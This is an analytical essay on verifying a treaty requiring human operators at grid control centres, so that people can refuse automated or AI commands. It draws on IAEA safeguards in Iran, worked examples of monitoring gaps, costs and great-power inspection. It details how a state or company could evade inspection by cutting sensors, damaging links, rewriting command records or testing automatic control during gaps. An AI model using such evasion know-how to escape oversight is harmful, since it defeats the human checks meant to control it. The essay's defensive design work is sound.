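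In the earlier example of 100 plutonium containers, inspectors had to measure 44 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of four that a state had emptied. Suppose 60 of the containers have intact seals and inspectors relied on a camera for the other 40, but the camera was dark for two days. Inspectors would then need to measure only 17 of the 40 to have the same chance.

Inspectors would also compare what they found with the plant's crane logs and shipping records for those two days. The new measurements would then become the starting point for later inspections.

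This procedure shows that the plutonium is in the store now, but not that it was there throughout the two days. That matters little for plutonium, which is dangerous only if it is missing, but much more for a control room, where the question is who was there during the gap.

### The recordings that stayed in Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. It began to reduce compliance in May 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the extra monitoring measures, including the Additional Protocol.

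The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2022) describes the temporary arrangement that followed. The cameras and instruments installed under the deal kept running, and inspectors serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the IAEA could review them and recover what it had missed.

In June 2021 an incident that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Sawt Beirut reported that the incident destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there, that Iran then removed all four, and that the destroyed camera's footage was still missing in early 2022. Iran let inspectors install replacements in December 2021, but the IAEA could not be certain that nobody had made centrifuge parts there in the meantime.

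Iran then moved the work to Isfahan. The IAEA (2022) reported that inspectors sealed all the production machines at Karaj on 22 January 2022 and set up cameras in the new workshop two days later. The inspectors had no access to the recordings. An Iranian envoy said in April that the recordings would stay in Iran until the deal was fully back in force, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*.

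On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove the monitoring equipment. Over the next three days inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at the Natanz plant and a flow monitor at a heavy-water plant. About 40 cameras that Iran had to accept under its basic safeguards agreement were not affected, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was back within three to four weeks. The equipment was still not back after 12 weeks, and the IAEA's September 2022 report set out what recovery would now take. Iran would have to hand over all its records for the period, and inspectors would have to check them for consistency, apply additional safeguards measures, and establish whether the stored recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all of that succeeded, "considerable challenges"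 would remain in reconciling Iran's declared centrifuges with the situation before February 2021. Three years later, the IAEA (2025) reported that it would not be possible to restore this knowledge.

The 2021 arrangement was better than switching the cameras off, but the only recordings were kept in the country being monitored. An encrypted copy in a neutral country, which neither side could open alone, would have preserved whatever the Karaj camera had sent before the incident. A staffing treaty should require such a copy from the start, because a government already in a dispute with inspectors is unlikely to agree to one.

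### After the attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities that day and the IAEA cancelled the visit. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

The IAEA stopped its inspections for safety reasons and decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes a partial return. Inspectors went back to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August, and in September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November. By late February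 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility except one in early construction, but into none of the attacked ones.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the inspections stopped. Between then and early June, inspectors visited only Bushehr. On 9 September the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026).

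Inspectors have still not seen the Isfahan enrichment plant. According to a confidential IAEA report of 13 November, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know the plant's exact location, its status "or whether it contains nuclear material". Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex that was targeted in June 2025.

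The IAEA never had a baseline for this plant, so strictly speaking it has not lost continuity of knowledge there. It might have had one if Iran had not stopped applying the rule on early design information in February 2021.

### Uranium and centrifuges

The IAEA had good knowledge of Iran's uranium until the attacks. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of those 440.9 kilograms. If all 440.9 kilograms were enriched to 60 per cent, they would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

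Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. The IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form or where. Satellite pictures from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried.

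Much of this knowledge is recoverable. If Iran presented the containers, inspectors could measure the uranium and compare it with the figures for June 2025. But the bombing may have buried or dispersed some of the uranium, which would leave a discrepancy that nobody could fully explain.

The gap in the IAEA's knowledge of Iran's centrifuges began in February 2021, when the agency lost access to the workshops that make, assemble and test them. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly until June 2025, so they could count the centrifuges installed there, but they could not tell how many more Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

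Counting Iran's centrifuges now would not restore continuity of knowledge. If Iran declared 1,000 spare machines and showed inspectors all 1,000, the inspectors could not rule out another 200, because they would have no reliable production figure to compare with the declaration.

Without a count of Iran's centrifuges, the uranium is also harder to account for. Even if all 440.9 kilograms were found, the IAEA would have to ask whether Iran had used undeclared machines to enrich more.

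### Why Iran refuses and how the IAEA answers

In September 2026, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA told the Board that safe access to the attacked facilities was "materially impossible" and that the IAEA itself had withdrawn its inspectors because of the danger (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). Najafi cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances. On this view, Iran is unable to carry out its obligations but has not suspended them, and its attackers are to blame for the loss of continuity of knowledge. Iran has also claimed that the IAEA would pass secret information to Iran's attackers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

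The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that the safeguards agreement is still in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. In February 2026 Grossi told Iran that it could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The agency offered to discuss how inspectors could reach the damaged facilities, and to examine the Isfahan plant's design at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

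Iran's argument is strongest for the bombed sites. Entering them may be dangerous, and a report on where the uranium is now could help someone bomb it again. The argument is much weaker for paperwork, since Iran can show inspectors plans in Tehran without anyone entering a bombed site. The war also doesn't explain the loss of knowledge about centrifuges, because Iran ended centrifuge monitoring years before the first attack.

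A staffing treaty would face the same dispute, because grid control centres are obvious targets in a war and a current roster would help an attacker. The treaty should therefore state in advance what a government must still do when inspectors cannot visit safely. The government might have to report which centres are damaged, keep sending hashes of its attendance and command records, and begin talks on renewed access within a fixed number of days. Adding random numbers to the records before hashing them would stop an enemy from using the hashes to guess their contents.

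### What a gap leaves behind in a control room

Inspectors cannot measure past shifts at a control centre, but those shifts also leave no hidden stockpile of the kind that diverted nuclear material could create. The lasting danger is that someone has changed the equipment or that the operators have left.

Altered equipment is more like Iran's centrifuges than its uranium, because it gives a state the means to again break the rule requiring human control. A company might use a gap in monitoring to test automatic control, then disconnect it before inspectors returned.

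A dispersed workforce can be harder to restore than a cabinet. Operators who resigned may have moved away or found other jobs, and those who stayed may be out of practice. The new baseline must therefore cover the control system and the people still available to run it. It must also cover any control room the state has built or declared since the last inspection, as the Isfahan plant shows.

Inspectors can tolerate longer gaps in monitoring for some activities than for others. A workshop can make only a limited number of centrifuge parts in three or four weeks, but software already connected to a control room could take it over in one night.

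### Thirty days without monitoring

Suppose that on 1 April a cyberattack hits the invented control centre. The government disconnects the inspectorate's cameras, door reader and occupancy sensors, and bars inspectors until 1 May. The power stays on throughout. The company says authorised operators filled all five posts on each of the 90 shifts, or 450 posts in total.

#### What inspectors check first

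The company has disabled the centre's automatic controller, and the hardware that links it to the breakers is in storage elsewhere. Before the gap, the inspectorate estimated that reconnecting it would take six weeks. Work begun on 1 April would finish on 13 May, so inspectors who return on 1 May would have 12 days to examine the equipment before the controller could be ready.

Inspectors should begin by preserving evidence, much as the IAEA freezes material it has not yet measured. They copy any logs that the company's computers will soon overwrite, seal the equipment cabinets and ask the company to postpone non-urgent software changes. Meanwhile, another inspector checks who is in the control room and asks an operator to refuse a scheduled command to open a breaker, and the breaker stays closed.

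Inspectors next check the equipment. The electronic seals run on batteries, so they kept recording in April. The seal on the controller's cabinet recorded one opening, on 11 April, which lasted three hours and 20 minutes and matches a work order for a new power supply. The seal on the stored hardware is intact. Inspectors read the controller's memory with their own device and find the declared software.

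They then trace the network cables and find a switch (a device that connects parts of a computer network) that is not on the essential equipment list. The company says it installed the switch on 19 April to repair damage from the cyberattack. That is plausible, but the switch's log goes back only to 25 April, so nobody can tell what passed through it in the first six days.

Counting the operators takes longer. The register listed 30 people before the gap, and the company reports five resignations. Over two weeks inspectors identify 22 operators as they come on shift, and they meet three more who are on leave:

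(30 + 0 − 5) − 25 = 0

Everyone is accounted for, but the centre is weaker than before because it needs 25 operators to fill its posts and no longer has any to spare. Inspectors should try to interview the five who left, who may know what happened in April and whether anyone pushed them out.

#### What inspectors can recover

Power stations that the company does not own have recordings of calls with the control centre during 61 of the 90 shifts. The calls suggest that someone was at work, although software can imitate an operator's voice. They do not show that all five posts were filled. For the other 29 shifts, inspectors have only the company's own attendance log and payroll.

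The command records are also weaker evidence than usual. The consoles and substations kept storing hashes in April, but the government had cut the connection to the inspectorate. The company therefore had up to 30 days to rewrite the records at both ends to match. Neighbouring grid companies can confirm some of the larger switching actions, but not who ordered them.

| Question | Evidence | What the inspectorate can report |
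|---|---|---|
| Can operators refuse a command now? | Test on 1 May | Yes, on the route tested |
| Is the controller still disabled? | Seals, memory and cables | Yes, on the day of the check |
| What passed through the new switch before 25 April? | No log | Unknown |
| Are there enough operators? | 25 people identified | Yes, but with none to spare |
| Did people fill the 450 posts in April? | Calls on 61 shifts, company records | Unknown |
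| Who issued the commands in April? | Company records, some outside data | Unknown |

#### Reporting what nobody knows

The 450 posts make up about 8 per cent of the year's total, and the inspectorate should list them separately as unverified. Counting them as filled would let any government improve its record by switching off the sensors, while counting them as empty would accuse the company of something the inspectorate could not show.

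The IAEA kept to this distinction in January 2026, when it warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no diversion had taken place. That is different from finding that Iran had diverted material. Najafi used the same distinction to argue that the Board had no grounds for a finding of non-compliance. A staffing inspectorate should expect governments to make that argument whenever a gap leaves the inspectorate without evidence.

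The unknowns should still affect how often inspectors visit. The inspectorate cannot rule out that software ran the network in April through a route that has since been removed, and that the company's technicians learned from it. It might therefore cut its estimate of how long reconnecting the controller would take from six weeks to four. Monthly visits, which used to give about 12 days' warning, would then give none. Inspectors would have to visit every two weeks to have two weeks' warning.

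## Reaching a finding, paying for it and binding powerful states

IAEA inspectors gather the evidence, but the governments on the agency's Board decide whether a state has broken its agreement. A staffing inspectorate would need its own procedure for deciding whether a missing record amounts to a violation. It would also need the money to check thousands of shifts and the authority to apply the rule to the United States and China.

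### How an anomaly becomes a finding

When inspectors find an anomaly, a possible sign of diversion or misuse, they ask the state to explain it. They then check the explanation against the records and, if they can, measure the material again.

If the state's explanation is inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may take inspectors beyond the places they routinely visit. The model comprehensive agreement, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires the state's consent to this wider access. But if the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act at once, even while a dispute is unresolved.

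Meanwhile, analysts at headquarters compare the anomaly with everything else the agency knows about the country and write a state evaluation report. Under *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025), the agency also reviews these reports independently and tracks what share of anomalies it deals with in time. A staffing inspectorate should copy the independent review, because an analyst who has spent months on a discrepancy may find it hard to accept an ordinary explanation.

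The director general takes serious unresolved cases to the Board, whose 35 member states can vote on them. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to "non-compliance". It separately found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes both findings.

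Before the Board acts on an inability to verify, the model agreement requires it to consider how much assurance the inspections did provide and to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

A staffing treaty should treat both proof of an empty post and persistent refusal to explain gaps in the data as breaches. If only proof counted, a government could leave posts unstaffed and avoid a finding of breach by withholding the data. A single gap should not count as a breach, because equipment sometimes fails.

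### One missing week

Suppose data from the hypothetical control centre's door reader and occupancy sensors stop at midnight on a Sunday. The interruption triggers an alarm, and on Monday morning the inspectorate asks the company for an explanation. The company blames a damaged network link. The data resume a week later, but the inspectorate never receives the records for the missing week.

That week had 21 shifts and 105 posts to fill. According to the company's own attendance log, all 105 were filled. Inspectors made a surprise visit on Wednesday night and found five authorised people at their posts, so they have verified one shift and still need to account for the other 20.

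| What inspectors check | Broken sensor or link | Poor record | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruments | A fault that fits the gap | Working, but someone lost or overwrote the data | Someone disconnected them, or a fault with no clear cause |
| Private interviews | Operators describe normal shifts | Operators describe normal shifts | Some operators say the company sent them home |
| Calls recorded by power stations | Operators answered | Operators answered | Nobody answered, or the voices do not match |
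| Reserved commands | All have an operator's approval | All have an operator's approval | Some have no approval |

If only the link failed, the door reader should still hold its numbered records, and inspectors can copy them on site. If the instruments lost power, there may be no records to copy. The inspectorate would then have the equipment repaired, list the posts with missing records as unverified and make no finding against the state.

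A poor record is a breach of the duty to report, even if every operator came to work. For example, a technician might have replaced the reader's storage card without copying it. The company should correct its procedures, and the inspectorate should check that it has. Losing three weeks of records in a year would suggest something worse than carelessness.

A real fault in the link does not rule out a violation, because a company that wanted to go unobserved for a week could have damaged the link deliberately. Suppose that, across 100 centres, innocent faults cause five week-long gaps a year and deliberate interference causes one every two years. An inspectorate that accused a government after every gap would then be wrong ten times out of 11, on average.

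Suppose inspectors find that breaker 42, which is on the reserved list, opened during the week without anyone's approval. If this happens in 1 per cent of innocent gaps and half of deliberate ones, the chance that the gap was deliberate rises from 9 to 83 per cent. That justifies a full investigation. But if the inspectorate announced violations at that level of confidence, it would accuse about one innocent government for every five guilty ones, so it should first look for independent evidence, such as an operator's account of an empty night shift.

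### Wording the annual conclusion

The IAEA words its yearly conclusions, including those for 2024, according to the agreements each state has accepted. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws it only if the state has an Additional Protocol in force and the agency's evaluation has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. For other states with comprehensive agreements, it normally concludes only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities.

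For 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

In 2024 the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. It no longer draws them for states with an outdated small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for countries with little nuclear material, because it lacks the reports and inspection rights it would need (IAEA, 2025).

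A staffing inspectorate could be equally careful. If the rest of the control centre's year was in order, it could report that it had verified 1,075 of 1,095 shifts, found no violations in them and could not verify the other 20. It should not draw the broader conclusion that people controlled a country's whole grid unless inspectors could also look for undeclared control rooms.

The conclusion should also explain why something could not be verified. The EU's statement contrasts two countries where the IAEA could not verify some declared material in 2025. In Iran, the agency could draw no conclusion about material at several facilities and blamed the government's lack of cooperation. In Ukraine, conditions outside the government's control prevented the broader conclusion, but the agency still drew a conclusion and found nothing that raised a proliferation concern. Reports on who controls critical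 facilities should likewise distinguish between a government whose control centre is under enemy occupation and one that has locked inspectors out.

### Fifteen months to the Security Council

The IAEA's statute sets no deadline for reporting non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but needed a second resolution to refer it, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20 years* (2026). It passed that resolution almost 15 months later, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions.

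China and Russia voted against the referral. In a joint statement with Iran, they argued that it lacked a legal basis and "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, since either country can veto action. After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not comply. The two cases differ in what the permanent members were willing to do, which inspectors cannot control.

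A staffing inspectorate could not rely on such a slow process. A state that needed three months to automate a control centre would have finished a year before the referral. The treaty should therefore attach some consequences to the inspectorate's findings without a vote. For instance, an unexplained week could double the number of visits and require the company to keep its disabled controller at a site that inspectors guard.

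Treaties often let other members suspend their own obligations after a serious breach. Suspension would be a poor remedy here because it would allow more governments to remove their human operators.

### What the inspections would cost

Nuclear verification accounts for €171.4 million of the IAEA's €436.1 million operating budget for 2026, and the agency plans to spend the same in 2027. Its latest exact figure for fieldwork is 14,302 days in 2023. The IAEA says it has a core group of more than 275 inspectors, which works out at about 52 field days each.

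The table compares this capacity with what a staffing rule would require at 100 control centres, with 59 random checks a year at each. It assumes that each check takes three inspectors one day and that each inspector spends 52 days a year in the field.

| | IAEA safeguards, 2023–24 | Staffing rule at 100 centres |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | More than 1,380 | 100 |
| Visits a year | About 3,150 | 5,900 |
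| Days in the field | 14,302 | 17,700 |
| Inspectors | More than 275 | About 340 |

The IAEA's verification budget works out to about €12,000 per field day, including laboratories, equipment and headquarters staff. At that rate, checking the 100 centres would cost about €212 million a year, more than the agency spends on verification worldwide. The estimate is crude, since control centres need no plutonium laboratory and inspectors who lived nearby would travel less. Even so, random visits on this scale would require an organisation about as large as the IAEA's safeguards department.

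If inspectors spent as much time at the control centre as the IAEA spends at an average site, they would see very few of its shifts. Older IAEA figures list 13,612 field days and 1,314 facilities and other locations, or about ten days per site a year. Large plants get far more and small ones far less. In ten days, inspectors observing one shift a day would see at most ten of the control centre's 1,095 annual shifts. If the company broke the rule on 55 shifts, inspectors would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing a violation. If it broke the rule on one shift, the chance would be less than 1 per cent.

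Instruments would therefore have to provide almost all the evidence about ordinary shifts, so the inspectorate would depend on devices inside buildings it does not control. Cutting the budget for testing these devices would end up costing more than it saved.

Placing an observer on every shift at 100 centres would cost $40 million to $65 million a year in salaries. An inspector who worked 220 shifts a year could cover a fifth of a centre's shifts, so each centre would need five inspectors and 100 centres would need about 500. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year.

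Governments could afford observers at the most important centres, although the inspectorate would still need the command records. Posting observers at 1,000 facilities would take 5,000 people.

#### Members who pay late

The IAEA's experience suggests that governments would accept inspections more readily than they would pay for them. Its members refused to adjust the 2026 and 2027 budgets for inflation, which saved them €51 million. The agency also has no regular funding for another €40 million of verification work planned for 2026 and hopes donations will cover it. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) says repeated budgets of this kind are cuts in real terms, which the agency cannot sustain because the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing. The EU still supported the budget for the sake of consensus.

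Some IAEA members do not pay on time. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025.

Late payment would be especially dangerous for a staffing inspectorate. The United States and China would probably pay the largest shares, so either could weaken inspections of its own control centres by paying late. The IAEA has proposed a reserve equal to one-twelfth of its regular budget, or about a month's spending. A staffing inspectorate should hold at least a year's spending in reserve, and members should fund it before inspections begin.

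### Binding the United States and China

Comprehensive safeguards apply to states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) made no such promise and accept safeguards under voluntary-offer agreements. The IAEA selects only a few of the civilian facilities they offer, and the states can withdraw material from safeguards.

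The agency's conclusion for these five countries therefore covers only material under safeguards at the selected facilities. It states that this material remained in peaceful activities or that the state withdrew it as its agreement allows. The exception makes sense for countries that may legally have nuclear weapons, since an inspector who finds all the declared fuel at a French power station learns nothing about France's warheads.

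A staffing rule with the same exception would defeat its purpose. The United States and China develop the most capable AI systems, so their control rooms are among those where people most need to be able to refuse a command. Suppose one of them has 100 centres, ten of which break the rule, and offers inspectors only ten that comply. Inspectors would find no violations, however thoroughly they examined those ten. If they instead chose ten at random from a complete list, they would have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one violator.

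The treaty should therefore require every member to declare all its control centres and let the inspectorate choose among them. A government could exclude a centre that serves only military bases, but it should have to report how much of the grid that centre controls. Otherwise it could gradually move civilian substations under military control.

The IAEA offers little evidence that a great power would accept such terms, but Cold War arms control offers more. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Keeping 30 people at one factory takes 10,950 person-days a year, about three-quarters of the time the IAEA spent in the field worldwide in 2023.

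The governments accepted this intrusion because each got the same access in return. The United States and China could make a similar exchange, each sending a few inspectors to live near the other's main control centres. Their task would be harder than that of the Votkinsk inspectors, because a missile is hard to hide in a small van and has to leave by the gate, while a grid can be controlled from another building over a cable.

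National inspectors also raise suspicions of spying and bias. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that bilateral mechanisms use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and an institution's inspectors 5 per cent of the time. Multilateral mechanisms use an institution's inspectors about 47 per cent of the time. An institution's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and the members of a large treaty could not easily coordinate hundreds of inspections of one another.

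A staffing treaty could combine the two arrangements. The inspectorate would hold the data and write the reports, but teams inspecting American centres would include a Chinese inspector, and teams inspecting Chinese centres would include an American. Each government would then have a witness it trusted, but neither could publish a finding alone. Brazil and Argentina already inspect each other's nuclear facilities through their joint agency.

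### The debate over an IAEA for AI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Proposals for such a body usually concern the development of powerful models or the chips they run on, as does Krawec's comparison of IAEA tools. The debate is still useful for verifying human control of facilities, because much of it concerns what inspectors can achieve when a powerful government objects.

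Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, examined how international inspectorates dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia. In 2021 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the chemical weapons ban, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but Wasil noted that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation.

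Wasil concludes that inspectors can supply information that governments trust, but that enforcement depends on the great powers and changes with their politics. The 2026 vote on Iran supports this view. The inspectorate's evidence under a staffing rule would therefore have to be useful even if nobody punished the violator. If the United States learned that China had automated ten control centres, for example, it could at least plan for emergencies on the assumption that people there could no longer cut the power.

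Baker (2023) was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation would include developing secure ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and building an incomplete verification system that governments could extend quickly once they had the political will.

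#### Continuous monitoring with inspections behind it

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, propose a new organisation for an AI treaty instead of giving the job to the IAEA. The organisation would rely mainly on continuous monitoring for evidence. Its inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would also visit when the data showed an anomaly or a member asked. In the treaties the researchers studied, inspectors from institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties.

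This hybrid fits the staffing rule well, and its most useful feature is an automatic trigger. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member can request a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments do not use this right against a violator with a powerful protector. Their trigger would start an inspection without an accusation from any government.

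At a control centre, 24 hours without sensor data could trigger an inspection. If each of 100 centres lost its data for a day twice a year, that would mean 200 extra visits, a small addition to 5,900 random ones. The company would know that switching off the sensors brings inspectors. However, a government could still refuse to let them in.

#### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify ways AI differs from the weapons that existing inspectorates deal with. The same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 have largely lasted. AI companies may pay senior engineers $500,000 to $3 million a year, many times an inspector's salary.

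These objections are weaker against a staffing rule than against a treaty on AI models. Inspectors can see that nobody is at post 3 without judging whether a program is dangerous. The inspectorate could recruit mostly former grid operators and control engineers, although it would need some AI specialists to estimate how quickly new software could take over a centre. Those estimates would go out of date about as fast as the software, so the treaty should let the inspectorate revise them without new negotiations.

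Wasil cites scholars who argue that governments could create the IAEA because they agreed that the nuclear danger was real, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it plain. The staffing rule lacks this advantage, because no blackout or disaster has yet shown governments the danger of leaving a control room unstaffed. They may therefore be unwilling to spend €212 million a year to guard against it.

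A trial would be easier to justify. If the United States and China each opened two control centres, 59 checks a year at each centre would take 236 visits and about 700 person-days, roughly 5 per cent of the IAEA's fieldwork. Each government could find out whether the other would admit inspectors at night before either had to open its whole grid.
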